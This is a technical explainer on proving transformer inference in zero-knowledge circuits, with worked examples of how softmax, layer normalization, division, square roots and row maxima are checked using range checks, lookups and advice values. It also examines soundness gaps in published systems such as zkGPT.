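# Proving softmax, layer normalization and attention in zero-knowledge circuits

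## Why do softmax, layer normalization and attention not fit in a proof circuit?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement can be that a particular large language model produced a given text from a given prompt. The company that runs the model treats its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, as a trade secret, and the customer sees only the prompt and the reply. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show that the reply is what those weights compute from that prompt, without revealing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable inference, where inference means running a trained model.

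A customer who pays for a named model has little way to tell whether that model produced the answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider could save money: use a smaller model when traffic is heavy, use coarser weights than advertised, skip layers, shorten the context, reduce the reasoning budget, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, the customer can't detect it from the text alone. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, cites the switch to a smaller model as its motivation and mentions users who suspected OpenAI of this when GPT-4 seemed to get worse. Someone other than the developer could also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) considers a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user.

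The verifier can also be an authority. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a hypothetical investigator who sends prompts to a hosted model to see whether it produces illegal output. The developer could falsify the replies. The model's architecture is public, but its weights are secret, so the investigator is not allowed to inspect them.

Other kinds of evidence exist and cost much less. A provider can run the model on a chip that attests to the code it executed, but then the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Somebody else can repeat the computation, or compare fingerprints of its intermediate values, but that takes the weights, which, as Song points out, the customers of a closed model never get. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, argues that only a cryptographic proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and allows anyone to check it, at any later time, without the weights. (Sable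 as built is not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are public anyway.)

Proof circuits support only a very restricted kind of arithmetic. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a network design that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication suits this arithmetic well, but softmax and layer normalization do not, and attention includes softmax as an intermediate step.

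### Fields, circuits and witnesses

Proof systems of this kind calculate in a finite field, here the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Every sum and product is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 13, for instance, 9 + 7 is 3 and 5 · 6 is 4. Real systems use far larger primes. zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 255 bits, and Sable uses the 31-bit prime 2,130,706,433. Addition and multiplication in a field are exact, and every nonzero element has an inverse, but a field has no order, no fractions in the everyday sense and no rounding.

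Proof systems use finite-field arithmetic, despite its limits, because polynomials behave well in it. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* starts from the theorem that a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d over a field has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of low degree therefore agree at only a few points, and a verifier who compares them at one random point, out of some 2²⁵⁴ possible ones, will almost surely notice that they differ. This lets a verifier check billions of multiplications without redoing them. The method works only for computations that can be written as polynomials of modest degree, which is why softmax is difficult to prove.

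A circuit is the set of equations over the field that a correct computation must satisfy. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab, has a small example, the expression y = x₁³ + x₂². Its equations are

t₁ = x₁ · x₁,  t₂ = t₁ · x₁,  t₃ = x₂ · x₂,  y = t₂ + t₃.

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the prover fills in t₁ = 4, t₂ = 8, t₃ = 9 and y = 17. The private values among these are called the witness. In a proof of inference, the witness contains the weights and all intermediate results, while the prompt and the reply are usually public.

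The prover computes the values beforehand, on ordinary hardware and by whatever method is fastest, and the circuit's equations only check them. How well an operation fits in a circuit therefore depends on whether a few sums and products are enough to distinguish a right result from a wrong one, which is sometimes much easier than computing the result.

The equations alone would still let a prover pick convenient new weights for each customer. To prevent this, the prover first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that binds the prover to them and, in a zero-knowledge system, reveals nothing about them. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) describes all SNARKs, a family of short proofs, as having the prover commit to a witness and then prove that the committed witness is valid. In zkGPT, the provider commits to the weights once, in advance, and reuses that commitment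 for every user. The intermediate results depend on the prompt, so they need a new commitment each time.

### From real numbers to integers

Models calculate with fractions. To bring a fraction into the field, the prover multiplies it by a fixed factor, called the scale, and rounds to the nearest integer. With a scale of 100, 1.11 becomes 111. The scale is often a power of two, as it is for the softmax inputs in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025). Negative numbers map to the upper end of the field, so −1 becomes p − 1, which is 12 when p is 13.

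Adding numbers with the same scale leaves the scale unchanged, but multiplying them multiplies their scales. At a scale of 100, 1.11 and 2.22 are stored as 111 and 222. Their product is 24,642, which represents 2.4642 at a scale of 10,000, and the next multiplication raises the scale to a million. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* explains that earlier techniques could verify that 1.11 × 2.22 is 2.4642 but not that it rounds to 2.46, so in a long calculation the digits accumulate until they no longer fit. According to *Bionetta*, the older tool keras2circom lets the digits grow in this way, which limits its scaling factor per weight to about 10^(76/ℓ) in a network of ℓ layers. At thirty layers, the limit is roughly 340, or two and a half decimal digits.

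The remedy is to rescale after a multiplication by dividing by the surplus scale and rounding, which reduces 24,642 to 246. When the factors and the product have different scales, Qu and colleagues multiply by a fraction of two integers, C₁/C₂, that approximates the ratio they need, and then round. Either way, multiplying two fractions now ends in a rounded division. The field has no such operation, so even the "easy" parts of a transformer need a workaround.

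The integers also have to stay small compared with p. Sable's 31-bit prime is just below 2³¹, and Solberg says that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, while the denominator of a softmax over 2²⁰ entries can reach 2³⁰. If a value exceeded p, it would wrap around, and an equation could then hold modulo p but fail for the integers. A dishonest prover could use that to change the computation and still pass verification. A 255-bit prime leaves plenty of room, but arithmetic with it is slower.

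The server runs the model in floating-point arithmetic, which would be the more natural calculation to prove, but a floating-point result is not quite a function of its inputs. Solberg explains that it also depends on the program that multiplies the matrices, the number of requests the server handles together and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One altered choice of token then alters every later token. Emulating floating-point numbers inside a circuit is possible but inefficient. Qu and colleagues report that one earlier system needed thousands of relations to prove divisions and exponentials. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, try to handle approximate arithmetic directly, with a protocol whose claims hold only up to an error. Most systems, including zkLLM and zkGPT, instead prove an integer version of the model. Song objects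 that this version is a surrogate and not the model that serves customers.

### Sumcheck, range checks and lookup arguments

Sumcheck is an interactive protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a polynomial, summed over a huge set of inputs, gives a claimed total. After a short exchange of messages, the verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial at one random point, as a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains. Sumcheck suits matrix multiplication very well because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. In zkLLM, proving the product of an m × n matrix and an n × k matrix takes fewer steps than computing it, because the prover's work is proportional to mn + nk, the combined size of the inputs, while ordinary multiplication takes mnk steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving the training of language models, uses a single sumcheck construction for nearly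 all of a transformer's matrix work, including both products in attention.

A range check proves that a secret value lies in a given interval of integers, which restores some of the order that the field lacks. If the correct value must lie between 0 and 1,000, for example, a small negative number fails the check because the field represents it as a number just below p, far outside the interval. To prove that a value x lies between ℓ and r, Qu and colleagues check that x − ℓ and r − x are both small and non-negative. Each rounding needs a range check, and in zkGPT these checks, more than the additions and multiplications, were the prover's bottleneck.

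A lookup argument proves that every entry of a secret list occurs in a public table, without revealing which entry sits where. If each row of the table pairs an input with its output, the prover can show that it applied a function correctly, however awkward the function is, because all the function's values were computed in advance. But the table needs a row for every possible input, and the prover's time and memory tend to grow with the table's length, unless the table has a regular structure that lets the prover split it into smaller ones.

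### Attention, softmax and the two normalizations

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a row of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In an attention step it multiplies these rows by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. Stacked up, they form the matrices Q, K and V. With d for the length of a single query or key, the step computes

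Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The entry of QKᵀ/√d in row i and column j is an attention score, which measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension d of the vectors. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. These are different from the model's trained weights. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of the tokens it attends to, which moves information from one place in the text to another. In a model that generates text, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the scores for later tokens are left out. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads.

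For a row of scores z₁, …, zₙ, softmax is

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The exponential makes everything positive and stretches differences, so that a score one unit higher gets e ≈ 2.718 times the attention weight.

Normalization is a separate step that keeps the numbers in a row at a steady size as they pass through the layers, without which training tends to become unstable. GPT-2 uses layer normalization, or LayerNorm. For a row x₁, …, xₙ with mean μ and variance σ², the average of the squared distances (xⱼ − μ)², it computes

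LayerNorm(x)ⱼ = γⱼ · (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ.

The numbers γⱼ and βⱼ come from training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models, including the Qwen models that Solberg proves, use the simpler RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the added βⱼ and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x)ⱼ = γⱼ · xⱼ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε).

Older image networks often used batch normalization, whose mean and variance are constant after training. Sun and colleagues note that a prover can therefore merge it into the preceding layer. LayerNorm computes its mean and variance from the current row, so the prover must redo the square root and division for every token.

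### Subtracting the row maximum

The table gives the exact attention weights for a token that attends to four tokens with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, along with the results of computing those weights in two ways.

| Score | exp(score) | exp(score − 2) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3891 | 1.0000 | 0.6439 |
| 1 | 2.7183 | 0.3679 | 0.2369 |
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.1353 | 0.0871 |
| −1 | 0.3679 | 0.0498 | 0.0321 |
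| Sum | 11.4752 | 1.5530 | 1.0000 |

Dividing the second column by 11.4752 gives the same attention weights as dividing the third column by 1.5530, because softmax is shift-invariant. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes this property as follows: adding a constant to every entry of the input vector does not change the output distribution. This holds because exp(zᵢ − c) equals exp(zᵢ) · exp(−c), so the factor exp(−c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The shift c can be any constant, as long as it is the same for the whole row.

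To avoid overflow, ordinary software almost always uses the largest score in the row, here 2, as the shift. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and exp(89) already exceeds it. In the 16-bit format with a maximum of 65,504, exp(12) is too large. The exponential of a single high score would become infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN (not a number). Subtracting the largest score makes every exponent zero or negative, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1. The sum is at least 1, so the division is also safe.

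Provers also subtract the maximum, but for a slightly different reason. *ZKTorch* (2025), a compiler that turns machine-learning models into proofs, does so because the exponentials could otherwise fall outside the range of its lookup table. The shift doesn't change the result mathematically, but computing the maximum adds another operation to prove in the circuit.

### Where each operation fails

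The number e has no counterpart among the integers modulo p, so the circuit needs a rounded table of the exponential as a function on integers. A polynomial that reproduces this table can need a very high degree. Suppose the shifted scores run from −20 to 0 and both scores and outputs are scaled by 1,000, which gives 20,001 possible inputs. At a score of −7.601, the scaled exponential is just under 0.5 and rounds to 0, as it does for every lower score. The output is therefore zero at 12,400 inputs. At a score of 0 the output is 1,000, so a polynomial that matches the table is not the zero polynomial. By the theorem that Katz starts from, a nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so this one has degree at least 12,400.

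A prover would have to evaluate that expression separately for each score. Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in Solberg's measurements, has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces about 21 billion scores, even excluding each token's scores for later tokens.

Approximating the exponential with a polynomial only partly solves the problem. The series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … is accurate near zero, but at x = −20 its terms grow to around 40 million and must cancel almost perfectly to leave exp(−20), about two billionths. Getting the error below half a unit at this scale takes close to sixty terms, and each extra power of x multiplies the scale by 1,000 unless the prover rescales in between. Polynomials tailored to shorter intervals do better, and some earlier systems used them, but Sun and colleagues list lost accuracy and high overhead among their drawbacks.

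In a finite field, one can divide by anything except zero, but the result matches ordinary division only when there is no remainder, and divisions in a softmax nearly always leave one. Modulo 13, for example, the inverse of 2 is 7, because 2 · 7 = 14, which wraps around to 1. Dividing 6 by 2 therefore gives 6 · 7 = 42, which wraps around to 3, the ordinary quotient. But dividing 7 by 2 gives 7 · 7 = 49, which wraps around to 10, while ordinary arithmetic gives 3.5, or 3 or 4 after rounding. A circuit that checks this division with the equation 2 · c = 7 would accept c = 10, because 2 · 10 = 20 wraps around to 7, and would reject both 3 and 4.

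The row (4, 2, 0, 2) has mean 2 and variance 2, so LayerNorm (ignoring ε) has to divide by the square root of 2, about 1.414. The squares modulo 13 are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 12, so 2 has no square root in this field. Half of the nonzero elements of any such field with p above 2 have no square root; in Sable's field, for example, 3 has none. Even when a root exists, it is generally not a useful approximation of the real square root. Modulo 13, the roots of 3 are 4 and 9, while the real square root of 3 is about 1.732.

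The remaining operation is the maximum, which requires knowing which of two numbers is larger. A finite field has no ordering that is consistent with addition. If 1 were larger than 0, then repeatedly adding 1 to both sides would make 2 larger than 1, 3 larger than 2, and so on up to 12, and one more step would make 0 larger than 12. It would follow that 0 is larger than itself. Comparing the labels 0 to 12 as ordinary integers doesn't work either. The scores in the example, 2, 1, 0 and −1, have the labels 2, 1, 0 and 12, so the largest label belongs to the smallest score.

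### Why softmax is harder than an activation function

A neural network's activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the smoother GELU, also need comparisons or exponentials. But an activation function acts on one number at a time, so if its input is a 16-bit integer, a table of 65,536 pairs can list every possible input with its output. A lookup argument then proves that the input and output used in the computation are a pair in the table.

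Softmax has no such table, because each attention weight depends on every score in the row. In the example, the score 2 gets a weight of 0.6439 when the other three scores are 1, 0 and −1. If the last score rose from −1 to 2, that weight would fall to about 0.40, even though its own score had not changed. A table for softmax would therefore need an entry for every possible row. With four scores of 16 bits each, that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion entries, and each further token multiplies the number by 65,536. The shared table that serves Sable's lookups has only 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million. Sun and colleagues call listing all input-output pairs impractical for this reason. LayerNorm and RMSNorm have the same problem because every output depends on the whole row through the variance or the root mean square.

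Earlier research on proofs for neural networks could mostly ignore the problem because it dealt with simpler networks. Sun and colleagues observe that softmax usually comes after the output layer in those networks, where a proof can leave it out. A transformer has a softmax inside every attention head of every layer, and everything after it depends on the result.

The problem is tractable because softmax can be split into smaller steps: a shift for the whole row, an exponential for each shifted score, a sum, and a division. Each exponential has a single input, so the circuit can use a table for it. The prover can compute divisions, maximums and square roots outside the circuit and supply the results in the witness as advice, so the circuit only has to check each one with a few inequalities between integers.

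## How does a circuit check a division, a square root or a maximum?

Earlier proof systems for neural networks recomputed divisions, square roots and maximums inside the circuit, step by step, as a processor does. This works for any operation, because processors also build every operation from simple logic gates. But the proof must cover every gate, and a single division can take thousands.

### Repeating the operation in the circuit

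The usual starting point is bit decomposition. The prover supplies the binary digits b₀, b₁, b₂, … of a secret number x. The circuit checks that each digit is 0 or 1, using the equation b · (b − 1) = 0, and that b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … equals x. It can then use the bits for operations that field arithmetic doesn't provide, such as comparing two numbers from the highest bit down, rounding by dropping the lowest bits, or dividing using binary long division. In a field with a 61-bit prime, decomposing x takes 61 equations of the form b · (b − 1) = 0, before the comparison, rounding or division itself.

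Weng, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Mystique*. Their system multiplies matrices in the field, then converts the results to bits, and from fixed-point to floating-point numbers, for the other operations. On ResNet-101, an image classifier with over 100 layers, the proved version lost only 0.02% in accuracy compared with ordinary execution. But the circuits are large. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, report 3,000 to 11,000 multiplication gates for each exponential, division or reciprocal square root, not counting the conversion to bits. They attribute about 8 minutes of a ResNet-101 proof, more than 80% of its running time, to the non-linear functions.

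Floating-point circuits have become much smaller since then. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (2024) introduced the first circuits that fully comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. It reports 64 constraints per multiplication when a proof contains many multiplications, compared with one constraint for multiplying field elements.

Hao and colleagues keep everything in the field and replace bits with larger digits. Their prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, so a table listing a function's value for every field element would need about 2⁶¹ rows. They cut each number into digits of at most 12 bits, so a table of 4,096 rows is enough. A proof of inference looks up so many digits that setting up the table adds little work per lookup, and each lookup takes about as much work as two multiplications. A positive number of up to 60 bits has five such digits,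 so decomposing it takes about as much work as ten multiplications.

Digits have a trap that a small field makes visible. Modulo 13, a number needs four bits, or two digits from 0 to 3. The number 2 has the digits 0 and 2, since 0 · 4 + 2 = 2. But the digits 3 and 3 also pass the check, because 3 · 4 + 3 = 15 wraps around to 2. A dishonest prover could use them to make 2 look larger than 12, the largest number in the field. The circuit therefore also has to check that the number the digits spell out is less than p. If it already knows that x is in the lower half of the field, it can simply allow one bit fewer: three bits hold only the numbers 0 to 7, so 15 doesn't fit. (With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, zero is the only number that has a second set of digits. Other primes can have many more.)

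A circuit can compare two numbers digit by digit, as on paper. For example, 47 is less than 52 because 4 is less than 5, and it is less than 49 because the tens are equal and 7 is less than 9. One lookup per digit establishes whether that digit is smaller or equal, and one more lookup combines the results. Dropping the low digits rounds a positive number down, but this doesn't work for negative numbers, because the field stores −5 as p − 5, whose digits have little to do with those of 5. Hao and colleagues turn a negative x into −x − 1, drop the low digits, and turn the result back in the same way. To halve −5, they turn it into 4, drop the last binary digit to get 2, and turn that into −3, which is −2.5 rounded down.

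For division, Hao and colleagues use Goldschmidt's algorithm, a method from 1964 that improves a guess by multiplication. Suppose t is a guess for 1/x and x · t = 1 − e, where e is small. Then t · (1 + e) is a better guess, because x · t · (1 + e) = 1 − e². For x = 1.6 and t = 0.6, the product is 0.96, so e is 0.04. The improved guess is 0.624, and 1.6 · 0.624 = 0.9984. The circuit first scales x by a power of two into the interval from 1 to 2, looks up a first guess in a small table, improves it, and undoes the scaling. It rounds after nearly every multiplication. The figures they give for the parts add up to around 80 multiplications per division for numbers of five or six digits.

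They timed 100,000 evaluations of each function on a single thread, over a simulated 500-megabit-per-second connection, and ran Mystique in the same setting.

| Operation | Mystique | Hao and colleagues | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 618 s | 9.8 s | 63× |
| Reciprocal square root | 825 s | 11.8 s | 70× |
| Maximum of four numbers | 775 s | 9.3 s | 83× |

The speed comparison is fair, but the two systems don't compute quite the same thing. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed-point functions may be slightly less accurate than Mystique's floating-point ones. At about 0.1 milliseconds each, the divisions alone would still take days for a model with billions of attention scores if it divided every score separately.

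### Checking a result supplied as advice

One step of that division protocol already relies on a value supplied by the prover. To scale x, the circuit needs the position k of x's highest nonzero bit. Instead of searching for k, the circuit takes it from the prover and checks that x lies between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Qu and colleagues handle the entire division this way, with the prover supplying the quotient as advice and the circuit checking only that it is correct.

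In zkGPT, a division has the form

z = round(C₁ · x / (C₂ · y)),

where x, y and z are integers and C₁/C₂ corrects for their different scales. The prover finds C₁ and C₂ by searching the integers up to 65,536 for the fraction closest to the ratio it needs. Rounding to the nearest integer means that the exact quotient is at most half a unit away from z:

z − ½ ≤ C₁ · x / (C₂ · y) < z + ½.

Multiplying all three parts by 2 · C₂ · y removes the fractions:

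C₂ · y · (2z − 1) ≤ 2 · C₁ · x < C₂ · y · (2z + 1).

Everything is now an integer, and for integers "less than N" is the same as "at most N − 1". The relation becomes

C₂ · y · (2z − 1) ≤ 2 · C₁ · x ≤ C₂ · y · (2z + 1) − 1.

In the previous section's example, subtracting the maximum from the four attention scores and taking exponentials gave 1.0000, 0.3679, 0.1353 and 0.0498. At a scale of 256, these round to 256, 94, 35 and 13, which add up to 398, so the second token's attention weight is 94/398. If attention weights have a scale of 65,536, the prover computes 65,536 · 94 / 398 = 15,478.35 and supplies z = 15,478.

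Here C₁ is 65,536 and C₂ is 1. The left side of the relation is 398 · 30,955 = 12,320,090, the middle is 2 · 65,536 · 94 = 12,320,768, and the right side is 398 · 30,957 − 1 = 12,320,885. The middle value lies between the other two, so the circuit accepts 15,478. For 15,479, the left side would be 12,320,886, which is too large by 118. For 15,477, the right side would be 12,320,089, which is too small. Only one integer passes. (As a fraction, 15,478/65,536 is 0.2362, while the exact attention weight is 0.2369. Nearly all of this difference comes from rounding the exponentials to a scale of 256, not from the division.)

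The square root works the same way. If y = round(√x), then y − ½ ≤ √x < y + ½. Doubling and squaring gives

(2y − 1)² ≤ 4x ≤ (2y + 1)² − 1.

The previous section's row (4, 2, 0, 2) had a variance of 2, which has no square root modulo 13. Scaling the row by 100 multiplies the variance by 10,000, giving 20,000. The square root of 20,000 is about 141.42, so the prover supplies 141. The circuit checks that four times the variance, 80,000, is between 281² = 78,961 and 283² − 1 = 80,088, inclusive. The circuit never takes a square root in the field, so 20,000 doesn't need to have one there.

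Squaring both sides of an inequality is valid only when neither side is negative, so y must be at least 1. The relation therefore fails for x = 0, where the correct root is 0 but (2 · 0 − 1)² is 1, which is greater than 0. No other y passes either, so an honest prover can't prove the correct result. The constant ε in LayerNorm avoids this case as long as it doesn't round to zero.

Qu and colleagues count each of these checks as a single range relation, compared with the hundreds or thousands they attribute to earlier methods. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, because a range relation involves two inequalities, each of which needs at least one lookup. The saving is still large, and it comes entirely from checking the answer rather than computing it.

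Both relations assume that the model calculates with integers. Qu and colleagues name this as the main limitation of zkGPT, which can't directly prove floating-point inference. In *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that fixed-point encodings lose precision. Their system, ZIP, supports double-precision floating-point numbers with a technique based on relative error, which is a result's error as a fraction of its value.

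### From inequalities to range checks

The circuit can't check "at most" directly, so it computes the two gaps. In the example, the left gap is 12,320,768 − 12,320,090 = 678 and the right gap is 12,320,885 − 12,320,768 = 117. A lookup argument proves that both are in a table of the integers from 0 to some limit t. For the wrong answer 15,479, the left gap is −118, which the field stores as p − 118, far beyond the end of the table.

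The same table works for every division, even though the intervals have different widths. The two gaps always add up to the width of the interval, here 2 · 398 − 1 = 795. If neither gap is negative, neither can exceed the width, so a table that is longer than necessary still works.

This reasoning holds for ordinary integers, but it holds in the field only if none of the products wraps around. Suppose the modulus is 101 and we divide 7 by 2, with C₁ = C₂ = 1. The exact quotient is 3.5, which rounds up to 4, and the gaps for z = 4 are 14 − 14 = 0 and 17 − 14 = 3. But z = 29 also passes. Its left side is 2 · 57 = 114, which wraps around to 13, and its right side is 2 · 59 − 1 = 117, which wraps around to 16, so the gaps are 1 and 2. The values 54 and 79 pass too. In general, one field element passes for each possible value of the left gap, and only one of them is the true quotient. For 94/398,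 796 elements pass, of which 795 are wrong.

The false answers all depend on wraparound, so a separate range check on z eliminates them. In the small example, if z must lie between 0 and 15, the products never exceed 62, and 4 is the only answer left. In zkGPT, the constants and ordinary values have about 16 bits each, so C₂ · y · (2z + 1) has around 49 bits, or a few more if y is a sum over a long row. A product of that size fits below zkGPT's 255-bit prime, but not below a 31-bit prime such as Sable's.

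Qu and colleagues describe a range proof for the committed weights. They say that suitable scales keep each layer's results between 0 and 65,536. That is true for an honest prover, but a dishonest one can supply any field element as z. They don't describe a range check on z, and their soundness proof assumes that the relation over the field is equivalent to the rounding. An implementation needs a range check on every rounded value that no later lookup confines to a small range.

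The circuit must also establish that the divisor y lies between 1 and a known maximum. The derivation multiplied an inequality by y, which preserves its direction only if y is positive. For 6 divided by −2, the correct answer −3 fails, because −2 · (−7) = 14 is greater than 12. With a divisor of zero, the gaps would have to add up to −1, so no answer passes. These failures would only block an honest prover, but a divisor that is too large could let a dishonest prover pass a wrong answer. Modulo 101, the relation accepts 2 as the rounded value of 26/51, with both gaps equal to zero, although 26/51 rounds to 1. This happens because 2 · 51 wraps around to 1, so 51 acts as one half.

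The divisors in a transformer are standard deviations and sums of exponentials. These should be positive, but the proof has to show that they are. For a sum of exponentials, it can use a table with no negative outputs and the fact that the largest score contributes a full unit, which is 256 of the 398 in the example.

The range table can still be very long. Qu and colleagues note that the limit t can exceed 2³², which would require more than four billion rows. They use a lookup argument called Lasso to split the table into smaller ones. Every integer below 2³² can again be decomposed into digits, as 65,536 · h + l with h and l both between 0 and 65,535, so two lookups in a table of 65,536 rows replace one lookup in the full table. For instance, 100,000 splits into h = 1 and l = 34,464. Because 2³² is far smaller than the 255-bit prime, each number has only one such pair of digits, and the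 prover can't substitute another.

With Lasso, a prover making m lookups in a table of n rows, where the table is split into c parts, must commit to about 3cm + c · n^(1/c) field elements. For a million lookups in a table of 2³² rows, two parts give about 6.1 million elements and four parts about 12 million. Splitting the table further than necessary increases the total, because each lookup then involves more parts, while the small tables already add few elements.

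### The maximum

The largest entry of a row is also easy to check once the prover supplies it. A claimed maximum M is correct if no entry is greater than M and at least one entry equals M.

To prove that no entry is greater, the circuit computes M − xᵢ for every entry and checks that each difference is non-negative. Hao and colleagues do this with their digit-based comparison, and a range table would serve equally well. To prove that some entry is equal to M, they multiply all the differences together and check that

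(M − x₁) · (M − x₂) · … · (M − xₙ) = 0.

For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the correct maximum is 2. Subtracting each score from it gives the differences 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose product is 0. If the prover claims 1, the first difference is −1 and fails the range check. If it claims 3, the differences 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all non-negative, but their product is 24 instead of the required 0.

For a long row, the product wraps around many times, but this does no harm because p is prime, and a product modulo a prime is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Modulo 12, for example, the product 24 would wrap around to 0 and the circuit would accept the false maximum 3, whereas modulo 13 the product becomes 11. The multiplications also add little work compared with the comparisons, of which the circuit needs one for every entry.

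Only the condition that some entry equals M prevents a dishonest prover from changing what a token attends to without changing any model weights. Softmax uses the maximum only as a shift, which doesn't affect the exact result but does affect the rounded exponentials. Suppose the prover claims 8 as the maximum of the example row. No score is greater than 8, so every difference passes its range check. The shifted scores are −6, −7, −8 and −9. At a scale of 256, the exponential of −6 is 0.63, which rounds to 1, and the other three round to 0. The first token then gets an attention weight of 1 instead of 0.64, and the other three get 0.

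Qu and colleagues list the row maximum M among the constraints of an attention layer, but they give no relation that enforces it. Their exponential table would rule out an M that is too small if it contains only non-negative values of M minus a score, but it would not rule out one that is somewhat too large. The product that Hao and colleagues use would also rule out an M that is too large, and would add about one multiplication per score.

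### Merging two roundings into one

With advice, each rounding requires the prover to commit to one value and prove one range relation. Range relations are the bottleneck in zkGPT, so Qu and colleagues remove some roundings with a method they call constraint fusion. When one rounded result feeds directly into another rounding, the circuit can skip the first rounding and check only the final result.

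Suppose a circuit divides 48 by 10, rounds, divides by 2, and rounds again. The first division gives 4.8, which rounds to 5, and the second gives 2.5, which rounds to 3. After fusion, the circuit checks a single division by 20. The exact quotient is 2.4, so the prover supplies 2, and the circuit verifies that 20 · 3 ≤ 2 · 48 ≤ 20 · 5 − 1, or 60 ≤ 96 ≤ 99.

A square root can absorb a division in the same manner. If the first step computes C · x / D and the second takes the root, the fused check is

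(2z − 1)² · D ≤ 4 · C · x < (2z + 1)² · D.

Merging two steps adds a few multiplications but saves a rounding. Qu and colleagues classify steps by their most difficult operation and state which pairs are worth merging. The table's rows give the first step and its columns give the second.

| | Only + and × | Division | Square root | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only + and ×** | may help | may help | may help | doesn't pay |
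| **Division** | may help | pays | pays | doesn't pay |
| **Square root** | may help | pays | pays | doesn't pay |
| **Exponential** | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |

Merging a step that contains only additions and multiplications doesn't remove a rounding by itself, but it can bring together two roundings that can then be merged. The prover's software keeps merging until no useful merge is left.

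A circuit looks up exponentials in a table that has rows only for integers, so the input has to be rounded first. Merging an exponential with the step after it would require a new table for each layer, while unmerged exponentials can share one table across the model. Merging the exponential with the search for the maximum would require a table that covers every possible row of scores, which is 2⁵¹² entries for 32 scores of 16 bits each.

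In zkGPT, fusion removes nearly 30% of the roundings in attention and about half of those in normalization. In the paper's measurements on GPT-2, it reduced the time for lookups from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds and the total proving time from 33.2 to 21.8 seconds. Fusion also makes the numbers larger, because the fused check multiplies factors together without rounding in between. A 255-bit prime is large enough for these numbers, but a system with a small prime has less room to fuse roundings.

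Qu and colleagues also argue that fusion never increases the numerical error. Let q be the exact result of both steps for a given integer input. The fused circuit rounds q directly, so it returns the integer closest to q. The unfused circuit also returns an integer, which can't be closer. In the example, q is 2.4, so the fused result of 2 is off by 0.4 and the unfused result of 3 is off by 0.6.

The argument is correct for a single result but not always for values computed from it, because errors can cancel. Suppose the next step adds 1.4, which the circuit has rounded to 1. The true total is 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8. The unfused circuit gets 3 + 1 = 4, which is off by 0.2, while the fused one gets 2 + 1 = 3, which is off by 0.8. Fusion could therefore increase the error in a particular output of the network. Qu and colleagues compare the text quality of their integer model with that of the original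 GPT-2, but they don't compare versions with and without fusion.

Fusion should still help more often than it hurts. It rounds only once, so the result is off by at most half a unit. Without fusion, the error from the first rounding also passes through the second step, which can enlarge it. For example, if that step multiplies by 10, an error of half a unit grows to five units.

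## How does a circuit check an exponential?

A circuit can check a quotient with a multiplication and a square root with a squaring, because these simple operations undo the difficult ones. The logarithm undoes an exponential, but a circuit can't compute either one with a few sums and products. It therefore needs a table of exponentials or a formula that approximates them.

For each score in a softmax row, the circuit needs exp(−gap), where the gap is the row's shift minus the score. zkLLM uses a shift slightly larger than the row maximum, chosen so that the exponentials in the row already add up to one. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shift is about 2.44. At a scale of 256, the shift becomes 625 and the second token's score of 1 becomes 256, so the gap is 369. With outputs at a scale of 65,536, the exact result is 65,536 · exp(−369/256), or about 15,505.

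### One table for all gaps

Qu and colleagues list every possible gap in a table next to its rounded exponential, so each score takes a single lookup. At the scales above, row 369 would contain 15,505, the best possible integer. (Their printed formula for attention lacks the minus sign in the exponent. Taken literally, it would give the highest score the lowest attention weight.)

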